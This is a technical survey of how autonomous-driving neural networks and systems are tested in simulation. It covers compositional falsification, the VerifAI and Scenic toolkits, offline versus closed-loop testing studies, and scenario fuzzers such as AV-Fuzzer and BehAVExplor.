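Unlike a pixel-level attack, a counterexample from the semantic feature space changes the scene, for example by moving a car from one lane to the other. This changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, but a person still sees a car on a road. No attacker is necessary, because a real car could drive there, and the search needs no access to the inside of the network. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia accept that pixel-level attacks matter for security, but they argue that testers should prioritize changes that could arise naturally and errors that make the whole system fail.

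Some attacks fall between the two. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) randomly shifted the hue and saturation of small photographs while keeping their brightness. On these images, the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network of the time, fell to 5.7%. People can still recognise the objects by their shape, but a car will not encounter a street with a purple sky and green asphalt. A change that preserves the meaning of a picture may still be unrealistic, so the tester has to choose which features to vary, and over what ranges, to suit the intended use.

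### Splitting the system from the network

Even a small feature space is slow to search if every point requires a full simulation with the network in the loop. Dreossi and colleagues therefore divide the work in a method they call compositional falsification, which starts from the observation that in many scenes the network's output does not affect the outcome. A car moving very slowly 60 m from an obstacle may stop in time even if the network detects nothing, and a car 3 m from a wall at 40 mph will hit it whatever the network detects.

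To find the scenes where the answers do matter, the method replaces the network with two simple stand-ins. One always gives the right answer and the other always gives the wrong one. Neither needs any pictures, so the search covers only physical quantities such as speed and distance. One round has five steps:

1. Simulate the system with perfect perception and record the set of starting conditions $U^+_\varphi$ from which it meets the requirement $\varphi$.
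2. Do the same with always-wrong perception, which gives the set $U^-_\varphi$.
3. Compute the region of uncertainty, the starting conditions that are safe with perfect perception and unsafe with always-wrong perception: $U_{\mathrm{rou}} = U^+_\varphi \setminus U^-_\varphi$.
4. Test the real network on pictures that belong to this region, without simulating any driving, and collect the ones it gets wrong.
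5. Simulate the complete system, with the real network, from the corresponding starting conditions, and keep the runs that violate the requirement.

The fourth step takes little compute because it only requires drawing a picture and running the network on it once. Dreossi and colleagues sample points of the feature space with Halton or lattice sequences, record the network's outputs, and interpolate between them to get a simple function that approximates the network over the whole cube. If this function differs from the network too often on a fresh sample, they add more points and repeat. This loop is not guaranteed to end, although in their experience it always did. The finished approximation can be drawn as a map of where the network tends to fail.

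The falsifier estimates both safe sets from a finite number of simulations, so the borders of the region are approximate. If a starting condition fails with perfect perception, the method also reports it as a counterexample without running the real network there. But a false alarm from the network might make the car brake early and avoid the crash, so these cases need to be run with the real network before anyone relies on them.

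### The braking study

The first test system was a Simulink model of a car with an automatic gearbox and an emergency brake. A radar measures the distance to obstacles up to 30 m away. Beyond that, the system depends on the camera, and when the classifier detects an obstacle, the brake controller goes into a warning mode. The obstacle is a stationary car, and the distance to it must always stay above zero. Starting speeds ranged from 0 to 40 mph and starting distances from 0 to 60 m.

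The classifiers were AlexNet, from 2012, and Google's Inception-v3. Both are obsolete, so their weaknesses are only of historical interest. Dreossi and colleagues tested each on 1,000 generated pictures. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either of the two lanes but often missed one in the middle of the road, which suggested that its training data contained too few such pictures. Inception-v3 was the better classifier, but its mistakes were harder to approximate: on 300 new pictures, the approximation disagreed with Inception-v3 52 times and with AlexNet 26 times.

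A start at 25 mph and 40 m lies in the region of uncertainty. The distance fixes the second feature at 0.2, and the map of AlexNet's errors shows that at a brightness of 0.2 it misses cars whose sideways position is between 0.4 and 0.5. Dreossi and colleagues therefore paired this start with the picture $\gamma(0.5, 0.2, 0.2)$ and ran the complete system. The robustness value, which is the smallest distance during the run, was −24.60, a clear violation. The simulated car apparently continued 24.6 m past the obstacle, in a model that does not stop a car on impact. The table shows this run and the others they report.

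| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Picture | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | car in mid-road, missed | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | car in mid-road, missed | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | car in mid-road, missed | −24.38 |
| 27 | 45 | car moved to the right, detected | +9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | car moved to the left, detected | +12.41 |
| 28 | 50 | car missed | +9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | car missed | +7.40 |
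| 25 | 45 | car missed | +7.67 |

The two runs in which the classifier detected the car are a good control. They have the same speed and distance as the runs above them and differ only in the obstacle's sideways position, so the crash depended on the classifier's mistake.

In the last three runs the classifier made a mistake and the car still stopped in time. By definition, any start in the region leads to a crash if the network is wrong throughout the run. If these three starts lie inside the region, as they appear to in the plot of the results, AlexNet probably recognised the car in later pictures. A misclassified picture is therefore only a candidate counterexample, and a full simulation is needed to confirm it. The results can also change abruptly. At 25 mph, starting 5 m closer changes the value from +7.67 to −24.60, and jumps like this mislead a search that relies on gradual improvement.

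Inception-v3 made the misclassification at about 5 m, which did not affect the outcome because the radar covers that distance. The network recognised the cars in a neighbourhood of similar pictures but missed one at the point (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), where the second number corresponds to 4.88 m. From that distance the autonomous car crashed at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, as it did with perfect perception.

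### A cow on the road

The second study used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The car followed fixed waypoints, and a small network classified each camera image as "cow" or "not cow". If the network detected a cow, the car braked to a halt. Dreossi and colleagues had trained the network on 800 road images, and it classified 95% of another 200 correctly.

The feature space again had three dimensions: the cow's sideways position (within 4 m of the centre), the direction it was facing, and the strength of the red colour channel. Sampling this space revealed a cluster of errors in one corner and an isolated error elsewhere. Dreossi and colleagues then ran simulations with the misclassified images and report, without giving a count, that most ended with the car hitting the cow.

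This study left out the two stand-ins and the region of uncertainty and went straight from misclassified images to full simulations. That is practical when the scene is simple and nearly every miss is dangerous. But it means all the evidence that the region is useful comes from the Simulink car, and Dreossi and colleagues don't measure how many simulations the region saved there compared with a direct search.

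### Is always-wrong perception the worst case?

The method ignores every scene that is safe with both stand-ins. This is justified only if a real network, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, can never do more harm than one that is always wrong. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia write that the safe set under perfect perception "is expected" to contain the safe set under always-wrong perception. This is an assumption, not a theorem, and even if it holds, it does not cover networks that are right part of the time. There are $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible patterns of right and wrong answers over 40 pictures, and the stand-ins cover only two of them.

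A pattern in between can be worse. For example, a car is driving at 10 m/s, 30 m from a point in its path that a pedestrian will occupy from 4 to 6 seconds from now.

- If the network never detects the pedestrian, the car reaches the point after 3 seconds and has passed before the pedestrian gets there.
- If the network always detects the pedestrian, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 12.5 m.
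- If the network detects the pedestrian for one second and then loses track, the car slows to 6 m/s over the first 8 m and holds that speed. It needs another 3.7 seconds for the remaining 22 m, arrives after 4.7 seconds and hits the pedestrian.

The scene is safe with both perfect perception and always-wrong perception, so it lies outside the region of uncertainty, and the method would never test the network there.

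The assumption is reasonable in the braking study. The obstacle is stationary and directly ahead, so braking earlier or harder can't make things worse, and a network that never detects the obstacle causes the least braking. Flickering detection could do more harm only through the controller, for instance if the controller restarted a countdown every time the obstacle reappeared. The assumption becomes doubtful with moving obstacles, with traffic behind, or with a network that reports a distance. "Always wrong" has no single meaning for such a network, because overestimating the distance delays braking, while underestimating it can cause an emergency stop in front of a lorry.

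Flickering detection occurs in practice. Seshia reports a track test in which a car running the Apollo 3.5 driving software turned right while a pedestrian was crossing. He attributes the failure to the perception system, which lost track of the pedestrian several times. The test doesn't show whether never detecting the pedestrian would have been better or worse.

None of this affects the counterexamples that the method finds, because the last step confirms them on the complete system, but the method can miss other failures. A tester could run some of the tests on scenes outside the region, using the real network, or let the search choose when detection fails, as adaptive stress testing does with sensor errors. Dreossi and colleagues also mention turning the scheme into a proof of safety by verifying the two stand-in systems and covering the whole region. The objection is more serious for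 this plan, because the proof would also have to show that no mixture of right and wrong answers causes a crash outside the region.

### Do tests of the network alone predict failures of the car?

Testing a network on stored pictures takes much less computation than simulating a drive, so it would be useful if the results on pictures predicted the results in simulation. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which turn a camera picture into a steering angle without a separate perception component. The comparison used 90 simulated scenarios that varied 32 properties of the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings.

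In the component-level test, the network predicted steering angles from images of a drive by the simulator's own autopilot, without controlling the car. It failed if its average error was 2.5° or more. In the system-level test, the network drove the car, and it failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues chose the two limits to match. A car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 m in 2.7 seconds, and travelling that distance at an angle of 2.5° moves it about one metre sideways.

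| Network | Passed both | Passed alone, failed when driving | Failed alone, passed when driving | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios, nearly always because the component-level result was too optimistic. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors adding up. In one scenario the steering error stayed below 1° in every picture, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre. By the same geometry as above, a constant error of 1° takes a car one metre off course after 57 m, or about 7 seconds. Errors can't add up this way on stored pictures, because the next picture is the same whatever the network outputs.

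Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which component-level tests would be enough, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule, for Chauffeur on straight roads beside pavement, correctly predicted agreement between component-level and system-level results 71% of the time. They conclude that engineers can't use component-level results to reduce system-level testing.

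A network that failed a scenario when tested alone almost always failed it when driving too, but this is weaker support for testing the network alone than it seems, because these networks failed most scenarios anyway. Autumn failed 76 of 90 scenarios when driving, so always predicting failure would have been right 84% of the time. Autumn's failures when tested alone predicted failure when driving in 36 of 37 cases, which is better than that baseline.

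*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated an earlier version of the study, with two networks and 50 scenarios, and reached a different conclusion. Its first main objection was that the correct steering angles came from the autopilot, which followed a different path through the scenario, so its pictures differed from the network's. The second was that the original study averaged the error over the whole drive, which can hide a short, large error. If a network is wrong by 0.5° on 950 pictures and by 10° on 50, its average error is just under 1° and it passes.

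Stocco and colleagues looked only at the images recorded shortly before a failure, and took the correct steering angle for each from the most similar image in the training data. They also tested a small radio-controlled car on a physical track. With these changes, they found few false alarms and few missed failures, both in simulation and on the track. In most cases, the errors visibly built up before the car left its lane.

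The two results are compatible. The errors that cause a failure are often visible in the network's output, if one knows which images to examine. But Stocco and colleagues identified those images from drives that had already failed. Their method therefore helps explain a system-level failure, though it is much less useful to an engineer who wants to test the network without running a drive.

Results are similar for newer driving networks, which plan a path from sensor data. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for such planners on recorded data and in closed-loop simulation. The traditional measure on recorded data is the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the closed-loop driving score across seven planners,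 where −1 would be a perfect prediction, but the seven pairs of values it prints give −0.14. A newer score, NAVSIM, which combines collisions, road boundaries, progress and comfort, predicted the closed-loop score much better, with a correlation of 0.90, although across only eight planners.

NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. *iPad* (2025), which compares 20 training checkpoints of a single planner, reports a negative correlation between collision measures on recorded data and closed-loop performance. This may be because recorded traffic doesn't react, so a car behind that would have braked in reality drives into the planner's path. The closed-loop score also measures more than safety. It penalises slow driving, and the planner with the best collision result in the comparison by Wang and colleagues dropped from third place to fifth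 because it was too cautious. A weak correlation with this score therefore doesn't prove that the collision measure is bad at predicting collisions.

Other researchers try to improve component-level tests by giving dangerous errors more weight. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises standard detection scores for treating all errors equally, and rates each error by the effort the car would need to avoid the resulting collision. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a safety-oriented score and checks it against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, which is the relevant comparison. *MoDitector* (2025) instead runs the whole system and measures the errors of perception, prediction, planning and control separately, so that a tester can link a collision to the part that went wrong.

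*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) applies an idea close to the region of uncertainty while the car is driving. The method probes the planner with hypothetical objects to decide where the detector should look. In a simulated braking test with 465 runs per method, it missed the fewest occasions when the car had to brake. It had 2 preventable collisions, while the alternatives had between 5 and 8 each. If two methods were equally safe, ten collisions would still split at least as unevenly as 2 to 8 about one time in nine, so the collision counts alone can't establish which is safer.

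## How does VerifAI work, and what has it found?

VerifAI is a Python toolkit that connects a semantic feature space, a choice of samplers and a temporal logic monitor to a simulator. It treats the simulator as a black box, sending in a scene and receiving a trace without using the equations or the neural network that produced the trace. The same toolkit can therefore test a car in one simulator and an aircraft in another.

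### One run from start to finish

The user supplies a simulator, the system under test, a description of the scenes and a specification. In one of the 2019 demonstrations, a car had to drive around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. VerifAI's *Basic Usage* shows how to define the features for such a test. A continuous feature gets a range, such as 0.7 to 1 second for a reaction time, and a discrete feature gets a list of options. A run then has five steps:

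1. The sampler picks a value for every feature.
2. VerifAI acts as a server and sends these values over a network socket to a client, a small program that controls the simulator.
3. The client sets up the scene, runs the simulation with the car's own perception and control code in the loop, and sends back the trace.
4. The monitor computes a score from the trace, normally the robustness value.
5. An active sampler receives the score before it picks the next scene. If the score is below a threshold, VerifAI also adds the scene to the error table.

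The loop ends after a set number of runs or a time limit. Because the parts communicate through a socket, VerifAI can work with several simulators at once.

The user can write the specification in metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic with the same "always" and "eventually" operators, or as a Python function that scores the trace. One function in the documentation only compares a network's label with the correct label. With it, the loop finds component-level counterexamples without any driving, but an active sampler has only true-or-false verdicts to guide it.

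### Describing scenes in Scenic

Separate ranges are a poor description of traffic. If a program draws a car's position and direction independently, most of its cars will stand inside buildings or across the lane. Scenic, a language that several of VerifAI's developers helped create, lets the user describe a scene as a probability distribution with constraints. The following program adapts an example from VerifAI's documentation to the syntax of Scenic 3, with a random starting position and a constraint added:

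```
model scenic.simulators.newtonian.model
ego = new Object with velocity (0, Range(5, 15))
other = new Object at (Range(3, 7), Range(-4, 4)), with velocity (-10, 10)
require (distance to other) >= 5
terminate after 2 seconds
record final (distance to other) as dist
```

The first line loads the definitions for a simple physics simulator that comes with Scenic. The second creates the object under test, which Scenic calls `ego`. It starts at the origin and moves straight ahead at a speed chosen uniformly between 5 and 15 m/s. The third line places another object 3 to 7 m to the right and up to 4 m ahead or behind. This object moves left and forward at 10 m/s in each direction, so it crosses the path of `ego`.

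The fourth line is the constraint. Scenic draws a value for every range and checks whether the two objects are at least 5 m apart. If they are not, it discards the whole scene and draws again, a procedure called rejection sampling. Scenic rejects about 35% of this program's draws. The remaining scenes follow the original distribution, restricted to scenes that satisfy the constraint. A rejection takes little time because no simulation has started, but a very strict constraint can use up the allowed number of tries, which VerifAI's documentation gives as 2,000 by default. If only one draw in a thousand satisfies the constraint, all 2,000 tries fail about 14% of the time.

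The last two lines end the run after two seconds and save the distance between the objects at that moment. The example in the documentation uses a monitor that requires this final distance to be more than 1 m. This demonstrates the syntax but would be useless as a safety requirement. In the original example, the second object starts 5 m to the right. If the first object moves at 10 m/s, both are at the same point after half a second, yet they are 15 m apart when the run ends. No speed in the range gives a smaller final distance, so the falsifier cannot find a violation. If the program recorded the distance at every step and the monitor took the smallest value, speeds between about 8 and 12 m/s would violate the requirement.

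The version of Scenic in the 2019 toolkit described the starting scene, and the simulator's code determined what happened next. Scenic 2 added behaviours, so a program can also make a pedestrian cross when the car comes within a certain distance. In 2021, Viswanadha and colleagues extended VerifAI to support scenarios with these behaviours.

### Letting a sampler set some of the values

At first, a Scenic program always drew from the same distribution, which made it unsuitable for active search. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, solved this by adding external parameters, whose values are set by a sampler outside Scenic. In their example, a program draws the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution while Bayesian optimisation chooses the distance between them.

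To have VerifAI set the speed in the program above, the user would replace `Range(5, 15)` with `VerifaiRange(5, 15)`. Scenic still draws the position at random. VerifAI uses the Halton sequence by default, and adding the line `param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'` switches it to the cross-entropy method. For each scene, Scenic first gets all the external values from the sampler, then draws the remaining values and checks the constraints.

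When Scenic rejects a scene, there is no trace and so no robustness value, but an active sampler still needs a result. By default, Scenic returns a special value that marks the rejection. According to Scenic's documentation, the user can choose a different value. A high number would steer the search away from settings that often lead to rejected scenes. In the program above this would be a mistake, because rejection depends only on the position and the sampler sets only the speed, so the search would steer away from speeds that had not caused the rejections.

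The values that remain random also make the scores noisy. Suppose the sampler picks a speed of 10 m/s twice. If the second object starts level with the first in one run, they collide, and if it starts 4 m behind in the other, they never come closer than 4 m. The same speed then gets two very different scores, so the sampler may need several runs to evaluate it. An engineer can avoid this by making every value external, but then the search has more features to cover.

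External parameters also help with retraining, which needs many examples of a rare failure. Previously, an engineer had to write a new Scenic program concentrated on the failure to collect them. With external parameters, the engineer can keep the original program while the cross-entropy sampler shifts its distribution towards scenes that fail. An engineer who suspects where the failures are can start the sampler from a distribution centred there, although the sampler may have to approximate that distribution because it works with buckets.

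### The 2019 demonstrations

Dreossi and colleagues illustrated the toolkit with several small case studies. The traffic cone test ran in Webots, a robot simulator. The car followed its lane with ordinary image processing, while a neural network estimated the distance to the cones. When the estimate fell below 15 m, the car began to change lanes. The specification required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot during the lane change. The search varied each object's position and direction, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, the car's speed and a reaction time.

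VerifAI found a scene in which the network missed the cones, apparently because the vehicle behind them was orange. The autonomous car changed lanes too late and hit the orange vehicle. An orange car behind orange cones could easily occur on a real road. Dreossi and colleagues don't report rerunning the scene with only the colour changed, which would have confirmed the cause. They also report that active samplers found failures efficiently, but they give no counts.

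The feature space in VerifAI's documentation has the same kinds of features as the one in the 2019 test. It restricts the vehicle's colour to a region centred on orange-brown, which excludes white, black, silver and blue. If the 2019 test used these ranges, its designers had already directed the search towards the colour of the cones.

In the second case study the team recreated a March 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turning left hit a self-driving Uber going straight through a junction. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. A Scenic program placed the two moving cars at random points along their lanes, shifted one of the stopped cars up to half a metre sideways, and put another 5 to 8 m behind it. The car going straight either kept its speed or braked hard when a simulated "smart intersection" warned it about the turning car.

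This test used fuzzing rather than guided search. Scenic drew the scenes at random, and VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* notes that the score has no practical meaning in this example. The aim was to find how early the warning must arrive for the car to reliably avoid a crash. Dreossi and colleagues write that the method could determine this, but they don't give the answer. The test did not evaluate perception, because the danger came from blocked views and the warning did not depend on a camera.

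In the third case study, a neural network trained over 100,000 episodes controlled a cart that balances a pole. VerifAI varied the cart's starting position and tilt, as well as physical properties such as the mass and length of the pole. A run failed if the pole leaned too far or the cart moved too far from the centre. Although these limits were slightly looser than the 12 degrees and 2.4 m used in training, the controller still failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations.

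The paper describes the 1,000 configurations both as randomly sampled and as guided by the reward function. If they were random, the controller fails in about 3.8% of the chosen range, give or take 1.2 percentage points. If the search was guided, it may have concentrated on failures, which would make 3.8% an overestimate of the failure rate.

In the last case study, the team used the search to find training settings that worked, rather than failures. The task was to drive a small car out of a valley. The car has too little power to drive straight up the hill, so a network must learn to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Each point in the feature space was a training algorithm and an amount of training. The specification was the negation of the goal, so a "violation" meant that the trained network got the car up the hill. The search produced a table of successful settings. Each test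 requires training a network first, so this use is practical only when training is fast.

### Splitting a long drive into stages

A long simulation wastes time if the interesting part comes at the end. In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) split the scenario into stages and test each one separately. In their first case study, one car follows another along a road to a junction, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight on. The cars must always stay 5 to 15 m apart. After the junction, a box in one of nine colours stands by the road. Only a black box can confuse the follower's camera system.

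The method first simulates the approach to the junction many times and saves the positions and directions of both cars at the end of each run. It then uses these states as starting points for the three stages after the junction. It stops sampling a stage when the standard error of the average end state stabilizes. If a run of a later stage violates the requirement, the method joins it to the earlier run that led to its starting point.

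This works only if the requirement is memoryless, meaning that the current state is enough to tell whether the system violates it. A limit on the distance between two cars is memoryless, but "stop within 10 seconds of seeing an obstacle" is not, because the 10 seconds may start in one stage and end in the next. In *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia (2024) leave such requirements to future work, since the method would also have to store what remains to be satisfied.

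Splitting the scenario cut the number of simulator steps in the search for counterexamples by about half, on average over ten repetitions. The reduction was larger for estimating how often the system meets the requirement. The table shows the results with random sampling.

| Stage | Estimated chance of meeting the requirement | Runs | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to the junction | 1.00 | 76 | 1,100 |
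| Left turn | 0.91 | 187 | 657 |
| Straight on | 0.90 | 70 | 686 |
| Right turn | 0.88 | 50 | 868 |
| Stages combined | 0.90 | 383 | 778 |
| Complete drives | 0.88 | 639 | 1,796 |

The combined figure is the figure for the approach multiplied by the average of the figures for the three stages after the junction. The split version needed about 298,000 steps, while the complete drives needed about 1,148,000, or 3.85 times as many. The approach takes up roughly 60% of a complete drive, and the requirement held in all 76 runs of it, so most of each complete drive was spent on a stretch that produced no failures.

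The second case study put a wall or some oil barrels on the road before the approach. The split version gave an estimated 73% chance of meeting the requirement, against 69% for complete drives. The complete drives reached their limit of 100 runs before the estimate settled, which leaves an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points either way, so the comparison doesn't show whether splitting introduced an error. The separate estimates did show that the main problem was the wall, where the cars met the requirement in only 63% of runs.

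The saved states contain the cars' positions and directions but not their speeds or the internal state of their controllers. A run joined from two stages may therefore differ from a continuous drive, so it is worth simulating any counterexample again from start to finish. The average end state can also stabilize before the samples include a rare end state, such as a car that reaches the junction badly out of line. If only that state leads to a crash, the later stages will miss the crash.

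The experiments used only random and Halton sampling. An active sampler would need to keep a separate history for each stage as the program switches between stages. Yalcinkaya and colleagues also split the scenarios by hand, because Scenic's interface to Webots could not run the stages separately. The 2024 paper describes the splitting as automatic, but the results it summarises come from the 2023 experiments.

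### What the software supports now

Scenic and VerifAI are both still active. PyPI, the Python package index, lists a Scenic release on 7 May 2026 and a VerifAI release on 8 May 2026. VerifAI is open source and includes examples for Webots, the driving simulator CARLA and the flight simulator X-Plane. Its documentation covers random, Halton, cross-entropy, annealing and Bayesian samplers. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* adds the bandit sampler for several ranked requirements, and its *Running Falsification in Parallel* explains how to run simulations in several processes at once.

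According to its release notes, Scenic 3 uses three-dimensional shapes and traces rays between objects to check what is visible. Earlier versions described objects as flat boxes and ignored whether one object hid another, so they could count a pedestrian behind a van as visible, which would give the camera image a wrong label. Users can also now write constraints over time in temporal logic, and save and replay simulations.

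Some of the 2019 demonstrations are now hard to repeat. The cart and mountain car examples depend on a library that conflicts with the software for other examples, and VerifAI's tutorial says they can't easily be run currently. The traffic cone and Tempe examples need the commercial 2018 version of Webots, although the developers think users could adapt them to newer versions.

The user still has to do much of the setup. A simulator without an existing interface needs a new client. According to VerifAI's *Servers and Clients*, the user fills in one function, which takes a scene and returns the outcome of the simulation. If the simulator will be used with Scenic, Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* also calls for a world model, which defines where objects may stand and what actions they can take. Even with CARLA, the user has to choose a map and connect the driving software under test.

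The user also chooses the features, their ranges and the specification. VerifAI does not check whether the ranges include the conditions the car will meet, or whether the specification expresses what the user meant. For moving scenarios in Scenic, the user must set a maximum number of time steps. At ten steps per second, a limit of 300 ends each run after 30 seconds, so the falsifier can't find a collision that would happen at 40 seconds.

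## How do fuzzers for driving software find failures?

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. In the late 1980s Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to Unix programs and crashed many of them. Later fuzzers start from valid inputs, such as a well-formed PDF file, and change small parts of them, because most programs reject random characters before their deeper code runs. Fuzzers for driving software start from valid traffic scenarios and change small parts of those.

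### The fuzzing loop

The tester supplies some starting scenarios, called seeds. A seed is a complete script, with a road, a route for the car under test and a list of what every other vehicle does. The fuzzer then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a seed from its collection, the corpus.
2. It mutates the seed, for instance by making one vehicle brake two seconds earlier.
3. It runs the new scenario in a simulator, with the driving software in control of the car.
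4. An oracle, a rule that defines failure, gives a verdict on the run.
5. Feedback, a measurement of the run, determines whether the new scenario joins the corpus as a seed for later rounds.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) separates the oracle's pass-or-fail verdict from the feedback, which in this tool is a continuous number such as the smallest distance to another road user. A falsifier uses the robustness value for both. A fuzzer whose only feedback is such a number is effectively a falsifier. *LawBreaker* (2022), which comes close to this, specifies traffic laws and searches for scenarios in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, breaks them. It outperformed random generation, with each search running 420 scenarios (20 at the start and 20 in each of 20 generations).

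A fuzzer edits scripts, whereas a falsifier usually varies a fixed list of features. If three other vehicles each choose a manoeuvre every second for 20 seconds, the script contains 60 choices, too many for most samplers to handle. The fuzzer therefore makes small changes to scripts that have already proved interesting. However, its scenarios follow no stated distribution, so the share that fail is not an estimate of how often the car would fail under any particular conditions.

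A fuzzer may also keep a scenario because it is new, even if the car was never in danger. In ordinary software, "new" usually means the input ran code that no earlier input had reached. Keeping new inputs helps when the fuzzer has to build on harmless-looking ones to reach a failure. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses coverage in this way to generate driving scenes.

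### Coverage inside a neural network

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because every picture goes through the same multiplications and additions. DeepXplore, published in 2017, therefore introduced neuron coverage, the fraction of neurons that at least one test input pushes above a threshold $t$. For a set of inputs $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \max_{x\in T}\mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

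As an oracle, DeepXplore uses several networks trained for the same task and looks for pictures on which they disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, and nobody has to label the picture. Starting from a picture that all the networks assign to class $c$, it changes the picture step by step to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)_c-\lambda_1F_j(x)_c+\lambda_2f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)_c$ is network $k$'s confidence in class $c$, and $f_n$ is the output of a neuron that no earlier input activated. The first two terms make network $j$'s prediction differ from the others', and the last raises coverage. This method misses mistakes that all the networks share.

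DeepTest, from 2018, uses metamorphic tests, which check how the output responds to a known change in the input. Adding fog, rain or blur to an image of a road doesn't change the correct steering angle. DeepTest reports an error if the squared difference between the network's angle for the altered image and the correct angle exceeds $\lambda$ times the network's mean squared error on the original images. With a mean squared error of 4 square degrees and $\lambda=4$, the tolerance is 4°. DeepTest found thousands of errors in three steering networks from a Udacity competition. But it also shifts and rotates images, and an image shifted sideways looks as if the car has drifted in its lane, which would change the correct angle.

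Both tools assume that higher neuron coverage makes a better test set. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by adding a coverage-raising term to standard adversarial attacks. Test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular classes. This is a strong reason not to use neuron coverage as a target, although the experiments did not involve driving.

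### AV-Fuzzer

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested version 3.5 of Apollo, driving software with separate modules for perception, prediction of other vehicles' behaviour, planning and control. The LGSVL simulator generated camera and lidar data, so the perception networks were part of the closed loop. The fuzzer controls only the other vehicles. At each step it can make them keep their lane, change lanes, or speed up or slow down towards a target speed.

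The feedback is the safety potential,

$$\delta=d_{\mathrm{safe}}-d_{\mathrm{stop}},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\mathrm{stop}}$ is the distance it needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 m. With 30 m free, $\delta$ is −7.5, which is not yet a crash because the car can brake harder. A scenario's score is its lowest $\delta$, measured four times a second. This is the robustness value of the requirement "always $\delta \ge 0$".

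The search combines three methods:

- A genetic algorithm maintains a population of scenarios and favours the dangerous ones. It changes single manoeuvres at random and swaps vehicles between scenarios.
- When the genetic algorithm finds a near miss, it pauses while a local fuzzer tries variations of that scenario for five generations, at twice the mutation rate.
- If the scores stop improving, the search restarts. It generates 1,000 random scenarios, compares their planned trajectories with all earlier ones, and continues from the most different. The comparison needs no simulation.

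Each method in the comparison ran for ten hours on a simulated motorway and ten on a simulated urban road, enough for about 330 scenarios in total at 3.6 minutes each. AV-Fuzzer found 13 violations, adaptive stress testing 5 and random fuzzing 1. Li and colleagues sorted the 13 into five types by trajectory and apparent cause. In one type, Apollo perceived two cars driving side by side as a single car in the next lane and accelerated into the other car. In another, a car moving at 4.56 m/s drifted into Apollo's lane while Apollo estimated its speed as zero.

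After 200 hours, AV-Fuzzer had found 59 violations but no new types. Adaptive stress testing had found two of the five types, and random fuzzing had found one. Li and colleagues interpret the lack of new types as saturation. That is reasonable for this search on these two roads, but a different search or a third road could still find other types.

### BehAVExplor

A fuzzer that rewards only danger tends to rediscover the same crash. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, also reward new behaviour by the car under test. Their program samples the car's motion every 0.1 seconds and slides a one-second window along the recording. It summarises each window with eight statistics per quantity, such as the mean and the variance, and a clustering algorithm sorts the windows into ten groups. Each run becomes a string of group numbers, and the distance between two runs is

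$$\frac{\text{positions that differ}+\text{difference in length}}{\text{length of the longer string}}.$$

For example, the strings 1 1 2 2 3 and 1 1 2 4 4 3 3 3 differ in two of the first five positions and by three in length, so their distance is 5/8, or 0.625. The fuzzer keeps a new scenario as a seed if its distance to every earlier seed exceeds 0.4, or if it came closer to a violation than the seed it was made from. The fuzzer adds scenarios that fail to the results and doesn't use them as seeds.

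Each seed also has an "energy" that sets its chance of selection. The energy rises when a mutated copy fails or comes closer to failing, and falls a little with every selection. For seeds with high energy, the fuzzer adjusts only the positions and speeds of other vehicles along their routes. For the other seeds, it draws new routes.

The measure of closeness to a violation can score a run as worse than one that came much closer to a crash. It adds the smallest distances to another vehicle and to an illegal line, plus a term for reaching the destination, and lower totals count as worse. Suppose two runs both reach the destination. In the first, the car passes 0.5 m from another vehicle and 3 m from the line. In the second, the distances are 2 m and 1 m. The second run gets the lower total, so it counts as worse. Taking the minimum, as falsifiers do for "and", would rank the first run as worse.

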